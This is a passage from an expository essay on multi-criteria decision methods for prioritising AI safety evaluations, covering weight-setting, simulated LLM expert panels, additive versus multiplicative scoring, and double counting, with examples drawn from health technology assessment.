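If weights are so unreliable, a team might prefer to make them all equal. Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) gives this idea some support. In predictions such as how well students would do in graduate school, formulas with equal weights often did nearly as well as those with statistically fitted weights, and better than experts' judgments. One reason is that fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the data. Another is that the predictors tend to agree, so the exact weights make little difference. Students with good grades, for example, usually have good test scores too.

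But a university can eventually compare its predictions with the students' results, while no future event will show whether 0.35 was the right weight for severity. The weights represent how much the team would give up on one criterion to gain on another, so equal weights are wrong if the team does not value the swings equally.

The criteria also conflict for B and C, so the weights matter a lot. With equal weights, B scores 67.5 and C scores 62.5. Stretching the likelihood scale as before increases B's lead from 5 points to 15, so the effect of even equal weights depends on the ranges of the scales.

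A comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for training security staff, is just as sensitive to its weights. In *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation*, Kampourakis, Kavallieratos and colleagues (2025) scored both ranges from 1 to 5 on ten criteria and put more than half the total weight on realism and security. They reported weighted scores of 3.28 for PowerCyber and 2.65 for ENIGMA, although the published scores and weights give PowerCyber about 3.09. With equal weights, ENIGMA would rank first, with 29 points to PowerCyber's 24. Trying equal weights helps test whether a ranking depends on the weights, but it can't show which ranking is right.

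### Whose weights count

How much severity should count relative to likelihood is a value judgment, so experts have no special authority over the weights. In health care, patients and experts often want different weights, and patients disagree among themselves. Public bodies still often let experts set the weights, as the World Health Organization has done when ranking emerging diseases.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a public exercise with OpenAI to find out which risks the US public would like evaluations to measure. In June 2023, 1,000 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, voted on statements about what matters most for keeping the public safe from AI, choosing between two at a time. The organizers wrote 92 of the 136 statements and participants added the other 44, including the top five.

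The winner was about people understanding AI and not relying too much on something they don't understand. At a later meeting with OpenAI, participants worried about losing the ability to think critically and about trusting wrong answers. The Collective Intelligence Project recommended that companies and researchers create evaluations for overreliance. OpenAI agreed that the problem needed more thorough evaluation but did not commit to a particular test or date. In October 2025, it added an emotional reliance test to its standard safety tests, but that test covers a different part of the problem.

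The exercise shows that the public can draw attention to a neglected risk. Overreliance was in the top statement, but Saeri and colleagues' experts later ranked it only 20th out of 24 for severity. The votes can't serve as weights, however, because participants compared statements of very different breadth, such as one about using AI to help people rather than hurt them, and no statement specified how much harm a test might prevent. The result also depends on how one groups the statements. When the organizers sorted all 136 into categories, misuse was the highest-ranked type of risk.

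A better public exercise would describe specific swings, perhaps in a discrete choice experiment, and leave estimates of likelihood and feasibility to experts. The team could then calculate a separate ranking for each group of participants who gave similar weights. If C ranks first for one group and B for another, the decision-maker can see the disagreement, which an average would hide.

### Simulated panels

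Some researchers have replaced the panel with a language model. *Enhancing Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis with AI* (Svoboda and Lande, 2024) created seven "virtual experts" with GPT-4 and used AHP to choose how to protect a data center from attackers who manipulate its staff. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026), one model played ten stakeholders, including industry, unions and consumers, who each set weights for choosing a path for Germany's energy transition. Kampourakis and colleagues got their weights from ChatGPT 5, which played four experts.

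Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) noted that few people understand both AI development and a particular area of risk, and that consulting them is expensive. A simulated panel is an appealing alternative because it can answer the same day, explain every answer and repeat the exercise when the criteria change.

None of the three projects shows that real experts or stakeholders would choose the same weights. Kampourakis and colleagues report a consistency ratio of 0.069, but they prompted the model to check that the ratio was below 0.10. They acknowledge that their weights are only illustrative until human experts have tested them.

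The evidence for simulated panels is better when they estimate facts. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, asked simulated panels to predict how well AI agents would do on three cybersecurity benchmarks. The two most advanced models had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20 for guessing the average of the other results. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of human experts' on average. Such panels might help a team score likelihood.

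Weights are different because there is no correct answer to predict, and a team also needs to know how people disagree. Simulated panels lose much of that disagreement. When Lorenz and Fritz gave one model several expert roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer, the estimates differed by only 2.4 percentage points, and by 0.5 after the simulated experts had seen a summary of one another's views. Two human panels in an earlier study had differed by 16.6 points. Changing the underlying model affected the estimates more than changing the role did.

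Research on simulated opinion surveys also suggests that ten simulated stakeholders may provide little more than one opinion. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated respondents disagreed less than real people on every question and reproduced only about 24% of the variance in human answers. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) compared 50 models and found that asking them to answer as humans made their answers more alike, with a typical variance 61% lower than under neutral instructions.

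Models may also miss the most important details in a weighting question. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes an experiment in which small wording changes altered the meaning of moral scenarios. People changed their judgments, but the models gave nearly the same ratings. A model with this weakness could easily overlook a change in range. The review also reports that minor changes in a prompt's format can greatly affect the answers.

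More capable models may estimate facts better, but that will not give them the right to decide what the public should value. Letting a developer's model help decide which of that developer's risks to test first also creates a conflict of interest.

Simulated panels could still help rehearse a real one. In a study of ransomware, Lorenz and Fritz noticed that their simulated panels greatly underestimated the ransom paid. The models' explanations showed that most had started from the average over all attacks, including those where the victim paid nothing, although the question was meant to cover only attacks that ended in payment. After the researchers reworded the question, the estimates moved much closer to those of human experts. An evaluation team could look for similar ambiguities in its swing-weighting questions before putting them to real participants.

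## When a weighted sum gives the right ranking

Good scores and sensible weights don't guarantee a sensible ranking, because adding may be the wrong way to combine them. In the invented example, the weighted sums are 72.5 for project D, 68.5 for A, 66.5 for C and 64.5 for B. D ranks first although it covers a diffuse political risk that nobody knows how to test, and A ranks second although it covers a misuse risk that already has good tests. The arithmetic is correct, and none of the individual scores is unreasonable.

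### The condition for adding

With three or more criteria, an additive model can represent someone's preferences if and only if the criteria are mutually preferentially independent, meaning that trade-offs within any group of criteria don't depend on the criteria outside it. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, trace this theorem to Gerard Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960) and a 1976 textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa.

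An evaluation team could check this condition by asking its members about trade-offs. Suppose that, for a risk that is easy to test, they would accept a drop in the likelihood score from 60 to 40 in return for a rise in the severity score from 60 to 90. Would they accept the same trade-off for a risk that is hard to test? If the answer is yes for all the criteria and scores the team tries, the condition holds. It fails when feasibility falls to zero, because the project is then worthless whatever the risk's severity or likelihood.

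Preferential independence guarantees only that some additive formula exists. Teams usually look for that formula by scoring each criterion separately, which works only if an improvement on one criterion is worth the same amount whatever the scores on the others. Smith and Dyer call this second condition difference independence, and an ordinary weighted sum needs both conditions. In their paper, written as an argument between the two of them, Smith, a professor of decision science, starts out believing that preferential independence is enough. Health economists often use "preferential independence" to refer to both conditions.

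A small example shows how the two conditions come apart. Suppose the true value of a project is its severity multiplied by its feasibility, with both scores written as fractions. One project scores 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores 0.4 and 0.4:

| | Project with 0.9 and 0.1 | Project with 0.4 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| True value (product) | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Sum of the scores | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Sum of their logarithms | −2.41 | −1.83 |

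Adding the scores puts the wrong project first, but adding their logarithms gives the right order because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. A team that scored each criterion in the usual way would not find this additive formula. The formula also fails if any score is zero, since zero has no logarithm.

### The treacle and smallpox tests

*Treacle and smallpox* (Morton, 2017) proposes two simple checks for MCDA models in health care. A model passes the treacle test if a completely ineffective treatment can never outscore one that does patients some good. The test is named after Venice treacle, a popular but ineffective 17th-century remedy for bubonic plague. A model passes the smallpox test if a treatment for a disease that nobody has can never outscore a treatment for a disease that some people have.

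Many published models could fail because they add points for disease severity to the points for other criteria. If severity has a weight of 0.2, and smallpox scores 100 on it while a troublesome skin disease scores 30, smallpox vaccination starts with a 14-point lead. The skin treatment has to make up those points on other criteria, even though smallpox no longer exists outside laboratories.

Morton tried this on a real model that Wilson and colleagues had developed for an English primary care trust, a local health body. The model scored four proposals on seven criteria, including need (such as how common the disease is) and effectiveness. Proposal Y came first with 7.87, followed by W with 6.21, X with 5.45 and Z with 3.05. When Morton set Y's score for need to zero, its total fell to 6.09, still above X and Z. Setting effectiveness to zero as well left Y with 5.04, so the model would rank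 a useless treatment for a disease nobody has above Z, which might help patients.

Marsh and colleagues found the same flaw when they examined the German heart sensor study. Improved effectiveness had a weight of only 0.086, so a placebo with no effectiveness and top marks on the other 13 criteria would score 0.914 out of 1. This is an upper limit, because a placebo would probably do badly on some of the other criteria too. But even if it also scored zero for patient-reported outcomes, type of benefit, public health, clinical guidelines and cost-effectiveness, it could still reach about 0.56 because of factors such as a severe disease, a large number of patients and a well-reported trial. A treatment that worked but got half marks on every criterion would score lower, at 0.50.

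That study's model also gave a weight of 0.074 to treating a disease whose existing treatments have major limitations, and 0.086 to a major improvement in effectiveness. On these two criteria, a useless addition to bad treatments would therefore score almost as high as a big improvement over good ones. An evaluation team makes the same mistake if it gives a project points because existing tests are poor, without checking that the new test would be better.

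Morton argues that even if no committee would ever consider Venice treacle, nobody should trust a rule in hard cases if it gives absurd answers in easy ones. This goes a little too far, since a rule can work well enough over a limited range and fail outside it. Drug committees often stay within such a range because a regulator has already checked that the drugs work. Nobody makes this check for proposed AI evaluations, so the treacle test matters in practice for AI evaluators, who may well receive a proposal like project D, with an important risk and no workable method.

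### Adding and multiplying the four projects

Multiplying the scores instead of adding them reverses the ranking:

| Project | Weighted sum | Product of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A: well-tested misuse risk | 68.5 | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0 × 0.9 = 0 |
| B: emotional dependence | 64.5 | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.176 |
| C: sabotage by a model | 66.5 | 1 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.096 |
| D: diffuse political risk | 72.5 | 1 × 0.7 × 1 × 0 = 0 |

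The weighted sum fails the treacle test by ranking D first. D gets 35 points for severity, 17.5 for likelihood and 20 for the gap in existing tests, although nobody can build the test that would fill the gap. A is closer to the smallpox case, because its risk is real but already has enough tests. An even closer match would be an excellent, entirely new test for a catastrophe that cannot happen. With 0 for likelihood and 100 for everything else, it would score 75 and beat all four projects.

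The product gives the intuitive result for A and D, but this relies on their scores being exactly zero. "Nobody knows how to build a valid test" could mean that the task is impossible, or that a good research team would have a small chance of success. If that chance were 15%, D's product would be 0.105 and it would overtake C. At 26%, it would also overtake B. A team that multiplies scores should therefore give a zero only to a project it would reject regardless of its other scores.

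B's lead over C also depends on the severity scale. Multiplying treats a severity score of 40 as 40% as much harm as a score of 100. Suppose the team had used the scale from 1 to 1 million deaths, with equal points for each tenfold increase. A score of 40 would then mean about 250 deaths and a score of 100 would mean 1 million. Replacing the severity scores with deaths gives products of about 110 for B and 96,000 for C, so C ranks far above B. Multiplication solves the problem of the useless test, but it makes the choice of severity scale even more important.

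### Merged criteria and screens

If two criteria depend on each other, a team can sometimes replace them with one. Morton gives the example of someone choosing a home who likes to start the day with either a run or a swim. If a home is close to a park, being close to a pool adds nothing, so the two criteria should become "closeness to exercise facilities". In health care, analysts could merge effectiveness and severity by measuring how far a treatment closes the gap between patients' health and a reference level, such as 90% of normal life expectancy.

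For the AI projects, the team might merge severity and likelihood into expected harm, and the gap and feasibility into the improvement a new test is likely to bring. Multiplying within each pair gives expected harm of 72 for A, 36 for B, 30 for C and 70 for D. The improvement is 0 for A and D, 49 for B and 32 for C. If the team then adds the two merged criteria with their combined weights of 0.6 and 0.4, A scores 43.2, D 42, B 41.2 and C 30.8. A and D rank highest even though a new test would bring no improvement for either, because the size of the risk still adds to their scores. To avoid this, the team would have to merge all four criteria into one, such as the harm that the new test would help prevent.

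Screens are easier to apply. The team could require a score of at least 20 for both the gap and feasibility, which would remove A and D, then rank the rest by weighted sum. This is a softer version of OpenAI's approach, which uses only screens. It would reject the same projects as the product but rank C above B, so the team would build a different one. The choice also depends on the cutoffs, since a minimum feasibility of 50 would have removed C.

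### Multiplicative and multilinear models

Keeney and Raiffa's multiplicative model allows for degrees of dependence between criteria. Zamora, Garrison and colleagues (2021), in *Reconciling ACEA and MCDA*, use it to combine health with money for other consumption. For any two criteria, it is

V = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + Kk₁k₂u₁u₂

K = (1 − k₁ − k₂) / (k₁k₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the scores, from 0 to 1. k₁ is the value of an option with the best possible score on criterion 1 and the worst possible on criterion 2, and k₂ is the reverse. K measures how the criteria interact. If k₁ and k₂ add up to 1, K is zero and the model is additive. If they add up to less than 1, K is positive and the criteria are complements, so an improvement on one is worth more when the other is high. If they add up to more than 1, the criteria are substitutes, like the park and the pool.

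Substituting for K gives a simpler version:

V = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

Suppose criterion 1 is severity, criterion 2 is feasibility, and k₁ and k₂ are both 0.2. An extremely severe risk with no workable test scores 0.2, while a project with 0.3 on both criteria scores 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.054 = 0.174. The untestable risk ranks higher, so even a model called multiplicative can fail the treacle test. The model passes for certain only when k₁ is zero, because severity then adds nothing to the score without feasibility. If a perfect test for a trivial risk should also score zero, k₂ must be zero too, which leaves the plain product u₁u₂.

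Analysts can find the constants by asking people to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. For k₁, the certain outcome is a project on an extremely severe risk with no workable test. The gamble offers some chance of a perfect test for that risk, and otherwise a worthless test for a trivial risk. k₁ is the chance of the perfect test at which the two options are equally attractive. Someone who would take the gamble at a 1% chance has a k₁ below 0.01 and should multiply by feasibility.

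For more than two criteria, the general form is

1 + KV = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂)…(1 + Kkₙuₙ)

*Multiplicative Utility Functions* (Keeney, 1974) gives sufficient conditions for a utility function to be either additive or multiplicative. There are only as many conditions as criteria, and each involves trade-offs between two criteria or gambles on a single criterion, so ordinary decision makers have a reasonable chance of checking them.

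The multiplicative model uses the same constant, K, for every interaction. A multilinear model is more flexible because it has a separate constant for each criterion and each combination of criteria. A team could let severity and likelihood depend strongly on each other while treating another criterion as nearly independent. But four criteria need 15 constants, and a team is unlikely to set that many reliably if it struggles to agree on four weights.

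Ordinary weights don't affect a ranking based on the plain product. Multiplying all four projects' severity scores by 0.35, for example, would shrink every product by the same factor. A team that wants severity to count for more can use the weights as exponents, which gives B 0.61 and C 0.59 with the example's weights. However, the result is harder to interpret. If likelihood and feasibility are probabilities, and severity is proportional to harm, the plain product is the expected harm that a successful new test would address, scaled by the gap in existing tests. The weighted product doesn't have this meaning, because a probability raised to the power of 0.25 is no longer the probability of the same event.

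A team can multiply the scores for criteria that a project cannot do without, then add the scores for benefits that are valuable on their own. For example, a test might produce data that other researchers can use even if it never detects the risk. That benefit should still count toward the total when another score is zero.

### Multipliers in Thailand and England

Thailand has used an index called ISafE since 2004 to help choose medicines for its national list, which determines what public health insurance covers. According to *A Review on the Selection of Drugs in Thai Heath Care* (Jitruknatee, Tosanguan and colleagues, 2020), the letters stand for information, safety, ease of use and efficacy, and each medicine gets a score from 0 to 1. Morton cites ISafE as an example of a multiplicative model.

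The Thai procedure also includes a screen and keeps cost separate. Medicines that score above the median for their group go on to a cost comparison, in which analysts divide the daily cost of treatment by the ISafE score. Medicines with a low result are more likely to join the list. A medicine that costs $1.00 a day and scores 0.8 gets 1.25, so it ranks above one that costs $0.80 and scores 0.5, which gets 1.60. The screen compares medicines only with others in their group, so some will pass even if the whole group is poor.

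In England, NICE multiplies the health gain from a treatment by 1.2 or 1.7 when the disease is severe enough. According to the Office of Health Economics, a research organization in London, the multiplier is 1.2 if patients on existing care stand to lose at least 85% of the QALYs they could expect without the disease, or at least 12 QALYs. It rises to 1.7 if they stand to lose at least 95%, or at least 18 QALYs. A treatment that adds two QALYs can therefore count as adding 3.4, but a treatment that adds none still scores zero, however severe the disease.

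A multiplier has the same effect as a higher limit on cost per QALY. NICE used to accept £50,000 per QALY instead of £30,000 for some treatments at the end of life, which Morton notes was equivalent to multiplying those patients' QALYs by 5/3. NICE began using a standard range of £25,000 to £35,000 in April 2026. At the top of that range, the 1.7 multiplier is equivalent to a limit of £59,500.

This approach needs a good measure of the quantity it multiplies. NICE staff recently examined whether they could extend the severity multiplier from decisions about individual treatments to clinical guidelines. Gentilini, Hawksworth and colleagues report in *From Health Technology Assessment to Clinical Guidelines* (2026) that only 51 of 98 recent guidelines included the type of economic analysis the multiplier requires. In a sample of 15 guidelines, they could rarely calculate whether the multiplier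 applied, and it never applied in the cases they could calculate. AI evaluators would have even more difficulty, because they have no equivalent of the QALY for the benefit of a test.

### A multiplied ranking of AI benchmarks

A ranking posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2024 is a real attempt to decide which AI benchmarks people should build next. It covers more than 30 risks and takes its estimates of probability and severity from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organization. Its writers then judged how well existing benchmarks cover each risk, from 0 to 10, and calculated

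need for a new benchmark = probability × severity × (10 − coverage)

Six of the risks show how the formula works:

| Risk | Probability | Severity | Coverage | Need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mute news" (echo chambers) | 75% | 30 | 0 | 225 |
| Power concentration | 65% | 20 | 0 | 130 |
| Autonomous weapons | 80% | 20 | 3 | 112 |
| Loss of control | 60% | 50 | 7 | 90 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 25% | 90 | 8 | 45 |
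| Suffering on a massive scale | 5% | 200 | 6 | 40 |

The formula is sensible within limits, since it gives zero to a risk that cannot happen and to one that existing benchmarks cover perfectly. The writers also call their work a first attempt, admit that their coverage judgments are subjective, and publish the numbers, so readers can check what drives the ranking.

The severity estimates have a large effect on the ranking, which treats AI making weapons of mass destruction easier to create as three times as bad as echo chambers. If it were 15 times as bad, its severity would be 450 and its need would be 0.25 × 450 × 2 = 225, the same as for echo chambers. At 30 times as bad, its need would be 450 and it would rank first. Many people would consider even 30 times too low for a change that could lead to millions of deaths. The table also makes suffering on a massive scale only ten times as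 bad as a flood of online misinformation, which has a severity of 20.

Coverage matters just as much, and the score of 7 for loss of control is hard to reconcile with the post's text. The post mentions hardly any work on the subject besides one Anthropic report on sabotage, and it calls the need for more benchmarks urgent. A score of 2 would make its need 0.6 × 50 × 8 = 240, enough for first place. Small changes have large effects near the top of the coverage scale. Moving weapons of mass destruction from 8 to 9 would halve its need, and moving it to 7 would raise it by half.

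The formula also has no factor for feasibility. The results table describes power concentration as "unassessable" by existing benchmarks, and the resulting coverage score of 0 helps it reach a need of 130. Project D has the same problem. The proposed measure of power concentration, an index of how many companies develop the best models, would track the industry without testing any particular model. Similarly, the proposal for echo chambers would test how social media platforms recommend posts. Both could be useful, but an evaluator with access only to AI models couldn't build either as a model evaluation. If the team judged that it had a 10% chance of producing a useful test of power concentration, multiplying by that chance would reduce the need from 130 to 13.

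One reader objected that the ranking ignores the possibility that AI will rapidly improve itself, which would make the other risks worse. The reply was a suggestion to raise the probability of each risk to account for this. That could also change the order, because the 75% probability for echo chambers can rise by at most a third, while the 25% for weapons of mass destruction could double or even quadruple.

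### The case for keeping the sum

Supporters of additive models value their simplicity. Anyone can see how many points each criterion contributed to the total, and a committee can easily discuss whether those points make sense. Additive models are also less sensitive to consistent errors. If experts overestimate each of four factors by half, the product is about five times its true value, while the sum is only 50% too high. But the sum looks more stable partly because it doesn't reflect how uncertain the product is. When the benefit of a test depends on all four factors, a team that is unsure about each one should be very unsure about the benefit.

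Another defense is that the people using the model can correct its mistakes. *Incorporating MCDA into HTA* (Marsh, Thokala and colleagues, 2018) describes four cases in poorer countries. Three of them, in Thailand, Colombia and Ghana, combined disease severity with effectiveness or cost-effectiveness, which probably breaks the independence condition. Decision makers in Thailand, Ghana and the fourth country, Indonesia, discussed and checked the results before using them. The Indonesian panel also considered ethical issues that weren't in the model.

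This protection depends on the discussion having real influence. Colombia's health ministry used the scores more directly, adding technologies in order of score until it had spent the budget, which covered 70 of them. The 2018 critique of EVIDEM questions whether deliberation can make up for a model whose assumptions do not hold, and says that nobody appears to have studied this. The critics also reject the claim that adding is more practical, because an additive model can favor a treatment with no health benefit. Morton points out that multiplying takes only primary school arithmetic.

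The team would probably catch the problem with D during deliberation, because its zero for feasibility is easy to see and someone would ask why an impossible test came first. With B and C, adding the scores favors C and multiplying them favors B, but both are reasonable projects, so neither result would seem absurd. A team that used only the weighted sum might never notice that its choice of formula had decided which project ranked higher.

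## Double counting of criteria and of risks

The choice between projects B and C also depends on the list of criteria, and a team can reverse it by listing the same consideration twice. With equal weights on the four criteria, B (emotional dependence on chatbots) leads C (sabotage by a model) by 67.5 to 62.5. Suppose the team adds irreversibility as a fifth criterion. It already considered lasting damage when it scored severity, so it copies the severity scores, 40 for B and 100 for C. With equal weights on the five criteria, C leads by 70 to 62.

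The team has raised severity's share of the total from 25% to 40% without learning anything new about either risk. It might have rejected that change if asked.

### Overlap, correlation and interaction

Double counting occurs when the same effect influences the scores on more than one criterion, according to *Balancing costs and benefits at different stages of medical innovation* (Wahlster, Goetghebeur and colleagues, 2015), a review of 22 health care MCDAs. Double counting is easy to confuse with correlation and interaction, which need different treatment.

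Two criteria are correlated if options that score high on one tend to score high on the other. Across the four invented projects, likelihood and feasibility have a correlation of about 0.5, perhaps because a harm that already happens often is easier to study. They are still separate considerations, and a team that dropped likelihood as a duplicate would reverse the ranking just as surely as one that counted severity twice:

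| Criteria, equally weighted | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| The original four | 67.5 | 62.5 |
| The original four plus irreversibility, copied from severity | 62 | 70 |
| The original four without likelihood | 60 | 73.3 |

Two criteria interact when the value of a better score on one depends on the score on the other, as with severity and feasibility. Deleting either would be a mistake, so the team has to change the formula that combines the scores.

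Double counting doesn't show in the scores alone. Suppose the team had studied separately how long each harm would last and again arrived at 40 and 100. The table would look the same, but C's extra points would be justified. To check for double counting, a team can ask the scorers to write down the facts behind each score, then see whether the same lasting damage earned points on two criteria.

Two criteria can also overlap for some risks but not others. In the severity scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts, the levels for environmental damage run from reversible harm to irreversible habitat loss and beyond, and the top level for democratic norms includes "authoritarian lock-in". The levels for financial loss depend only on the amount. A team that used these severity scores and added irreversibility as a separate criterion would count permanence twice for environmental and political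 risks, but not for financial ones.

### Overlapping criteria in medicine

The most common overlap in health care MCDAs involves cost-effectiveness, which compares a treatment's extra cost with its extra benefit. A model that also scores cost or benefit separately counts that cost or benefit twice. In their 2018 critique, Marsh and colleagues report that over 40% of MCDAs for coverage or reimbursement decisions did this. They also report that over 40% included both disease severity and health gain in an additive model. This is a problem of interaction rather than double counting, since severity and health gain are different things but a given gain may be worth more to a sicker patient.

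The weights in the German heart sensor study illustrate how much overlap between criteria can matter. A treatment that works better scores higher on effectiveness (weight 0.086), and it may also improve patient-reported outcomes (0.082) and cost-effectiveness (0.068). Better results could therefore influence criteria with a combined weight of 0.236, almost three times the weight of effectiveness alone.

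Wahlster and colleagues found that 14 of the 22 studies they reviewed used cost-effectiveness as a criterion, and they recommend leaving it out. Wahlster and Goetghebeur also worked on the heart sensor study, published the same year, which included cost-effectiveness. Other overlaps are harder to spot. A study from Nepal used patients' age as a criterion partly because people of working age contribute to the economy, so economic considerations entered the model through both age and cost-effectiveness.

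Models for orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases, have similar problems. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) Models in Health Technology Assessment of Orphan Drugs* (Baran-Kooiker, Czech and Kooiker, 2018) reviewed 29 publications and identified overlaps in several models, including a Bulgarian model from *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Assessment and Appraisal of Orphan Drugs* (Iskrov, Miteva-Katrandzhieva and Stefanov, 2016).

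| Model | Overlapping criteria | Counted more than once |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian (Iskrov and colleagues) | Clinical effectiveness, health benefits, cost-effectiveness | Benefit |
| Dutch | Effectiveness, cost-effectiveness, budget impact, annual cost per patient | Benefit and cost |
| Polish | Evidence of clinical efficacy, cost-effectiveness, budget impact | Benefit and cost |
| EVIDEM | Type of benefit, effectiveness, patient-reported outcomes | Benefit |

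Baran-Kooiker and colleagues also warn about vague criteria. "Unmet need" can include the number of patients, the severity of their disease and the lack of other treatments, each of which may also be a separate criterion. Rarity can overlap with budget impact, since a drug for very few patients may earn points for both. If a model's designers intend such overlap, they should make it clear to the people doing the scoring.

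The Bulgarian model seems to have another overlap, which the review does not mention. In a pilot, stakeholders scored two hypothetical drugs, giving 70 points to one for a rare disease and 57 to one for an ultra-rare disease. The model judged clinical effectiveness partly by statistical significance, which is hard to reach with few patients, and the second drug got 2 points while the first got 5. On strength of evidence, the second drug got 3 points and the first got 8, because large trials are also difficult with few patients. Both criteria partly measure how certain it is that a drug works, and together they account for 8 of the 13 points between the drugs.

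### Why stakeholders keep overlapping criteria

People may want to keep an overlapping criterion because it represents something they care about. *Adaptation and Evaluation of a Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Model for Lyme Disease* (Aenishaenslin, Gern and colleagues, 2015) describes how nine Swiss stakeholders adapted a model from Quebec for ranking ways to prevent Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection. The group, which included officials, laboratory experts and a patient representative, kept all 12 original criteria and added four.

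One addition was the reduction in disseminated cases, in which the infection has spread through the body. The model already had criteria for the reduction in all human cases, which includes disseminated ones, and for reducing the risk from ticks, which matters mainly because it prevents cases. Each stakeholder gave these three criteria together between 22.5 and 50.9 of their 100 points. Aenishaenslin and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap may have inflated the importance of effectiveness.

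The stakeholders had a good reason for the addition. Doctors can usually treat early Lyme disease successfully, so a country that has had it for decades may worry most about severe cases. Two of the nine gave disseminated cases more weight than all cases. The researchers argue that deleting criteria stakeholders consider important makes the model less representative of the real issues and decision makers less likely to use it. But the group could have addressed its concern without the overlap by replacing the two criteria with early cases and disseminated cases, so that each patient counted once.

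The overlap may have done little harm in this study. A large communication campaign ranked first and the status quo second, with or without the four new criteria. Adding them changed the middle of the ranking, where special clinics for complex cases rose from seventh to fourth and vaccination fell from third to fifth. But this is weak evidence about double counting, because the comparison added or removed all four criteria at once. The study also used an outranking method, and a weighted sum might have been affected differently.

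### Overlapping risks

Risks can overlap, as criteria can. In the Delphi study, "weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to cause harm, and "dangerous capabilities" covers harm from what AI systems can do, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the two overlap in practice, since an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. The underlying taxonomy assigns each documented risk only to its most relevant category. But the experts read a description of dangerous capabilities that included harm by malicious people, so an expert could easily have had the same attack in mind when rating both categories.

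This does not make either rating wrong, but it causes trouble when a team uses the ranking to allocate a budget. Both categories are in the three-way tie for first place in mean severity, so a team with money for two evaluations could choose one for each and end up testing twice for help with biological weapons.

The team can't add the probabilities of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and weapons (21.0%), because the same catastrophe may count in both categories. The chance of a catastrophe in at least one category could be as low as 21.5%, if every weapons catastrophe is also a dangerous-capabilities catastrophe, or as high as 42.5%, if the two never occur together. The study did not collect joint probabilities, but it describes catastrophic outcomes as likely to be correlated.

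Competitive dynamics, the third risk in the tie, overlaps with other categories because it is a cause of harm. When developers in a race release unsafe systems, those systems cause harm through misalignment, dangerous capabilities or some other route. An expert who expects a catastrophe of this kind could reasonably count it under both competitive dynamics and, for example, misalignment.

Similar categories can also divide support for a risk. When the experts chose their top three concerns, 22.1% included disinformation and influence, and 21.6% included loss of consensus reality, in which personalized misinformation leaves people without shared facts. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and power centralization second with 23.5%. If the two information risks had been a single category and the experts had otherwise chosen the same way, between 22.1% and 43.7% would have included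 it, depending on how many chose both. The combined risk could have ranked anywhere from first to third, and another team could work out its rank from the researchers' published data.

The same thing can happen in a ranking by expected harm. A risk with 600 expected deaths ranks above one with 300, but if someone splits the first into three risks with 200 each, all three rank below the second. Broad categories avoid this but can hide important differences. For example, "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes both national programs for autonomous weapons and individuals misusing ordinary AI tools, and no single evaluation could assess both well.

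One evaluation can also be relevant to several risks. A test of how well a model persuades people might help prevent both election interference and fraud, and it should get credit for both because the harms are different. A test of how much a model helps with biological weapons is relevant to two of the Delphi categories, but the deaths it might prevent are the same in each, so they should count only once.

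### Repairs and their costs

A team can remove an overlap by deleting or merging criteria, but it must then decide where the freed weight goes. The stakeholders who tested the Bulgarian model removed a criterion for preventing disease. They thought it did not apply to these drugs, and one participant noted that the health benefits criterion partly covered it. They gave its 4 points to other criteria in the same category, which raised strength of evidence from 6 points to 8. Health benefits got none because it was in a different category. If prevention was part of health benefits, the change reduced the total weight on benefit and favored drugs with stronger evidence.

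Merging criteria also loses detail. If severity and irreversibility become one criterion, a reader cannot tell whether a project scored high because many people would die or because the damage would be permanent.

A team that wants to keep both criteria can set one weight for the pair and divide it between them. If severity and irreversibility share 25% in the invented example, B again leads C by 67.5 to 62.5. Aenishaenslin and colleagues recommend weighting whole categories for this reason, though their stakeholders were free to weight the 16 criteria directly. The method protects the balance between categories, but not within them. In the Lyme model, the side effects of an intervention were in the same category as the three overlapping criteria and had to share its weight with them. One stakeholder gave the category 40 points, with 32 going to the three criteria and 8 to side effects.

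In principle, a team can also weight the second criterion only for what it adds to the first. For patient-reported outcomes, this would be their value beyond the improvement already counted under effectiveness. Marsh and colleagues warn that such judgments put a considerable extra burden on participants. For irreversibility, the team could ask how much worse a permanent harm is than an otherwise identical temporary one. The team could use the answer only if its severity scores left out permanence, so it might have to score severity again.

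Another option is to run the model once with each criterion in an overlapping pair, leaving out the other, and compare the results. Suppose the team scores irreversibility separately and gives B 20 and C 90. B wins by 67.5 to 62.5 with severity and by 62.5 to 60 with irreversibility, so the team can choose B without resolving the overlap. If the irreversibility scores were 10 and 100, C would win the second run by 62.5 to 60, and the team would still have to decide which criterion to trust. The number of runs also grows quickly, since three overlapping pairs require eight runs. If an overlap is only partial, every run leaves out something that matters.

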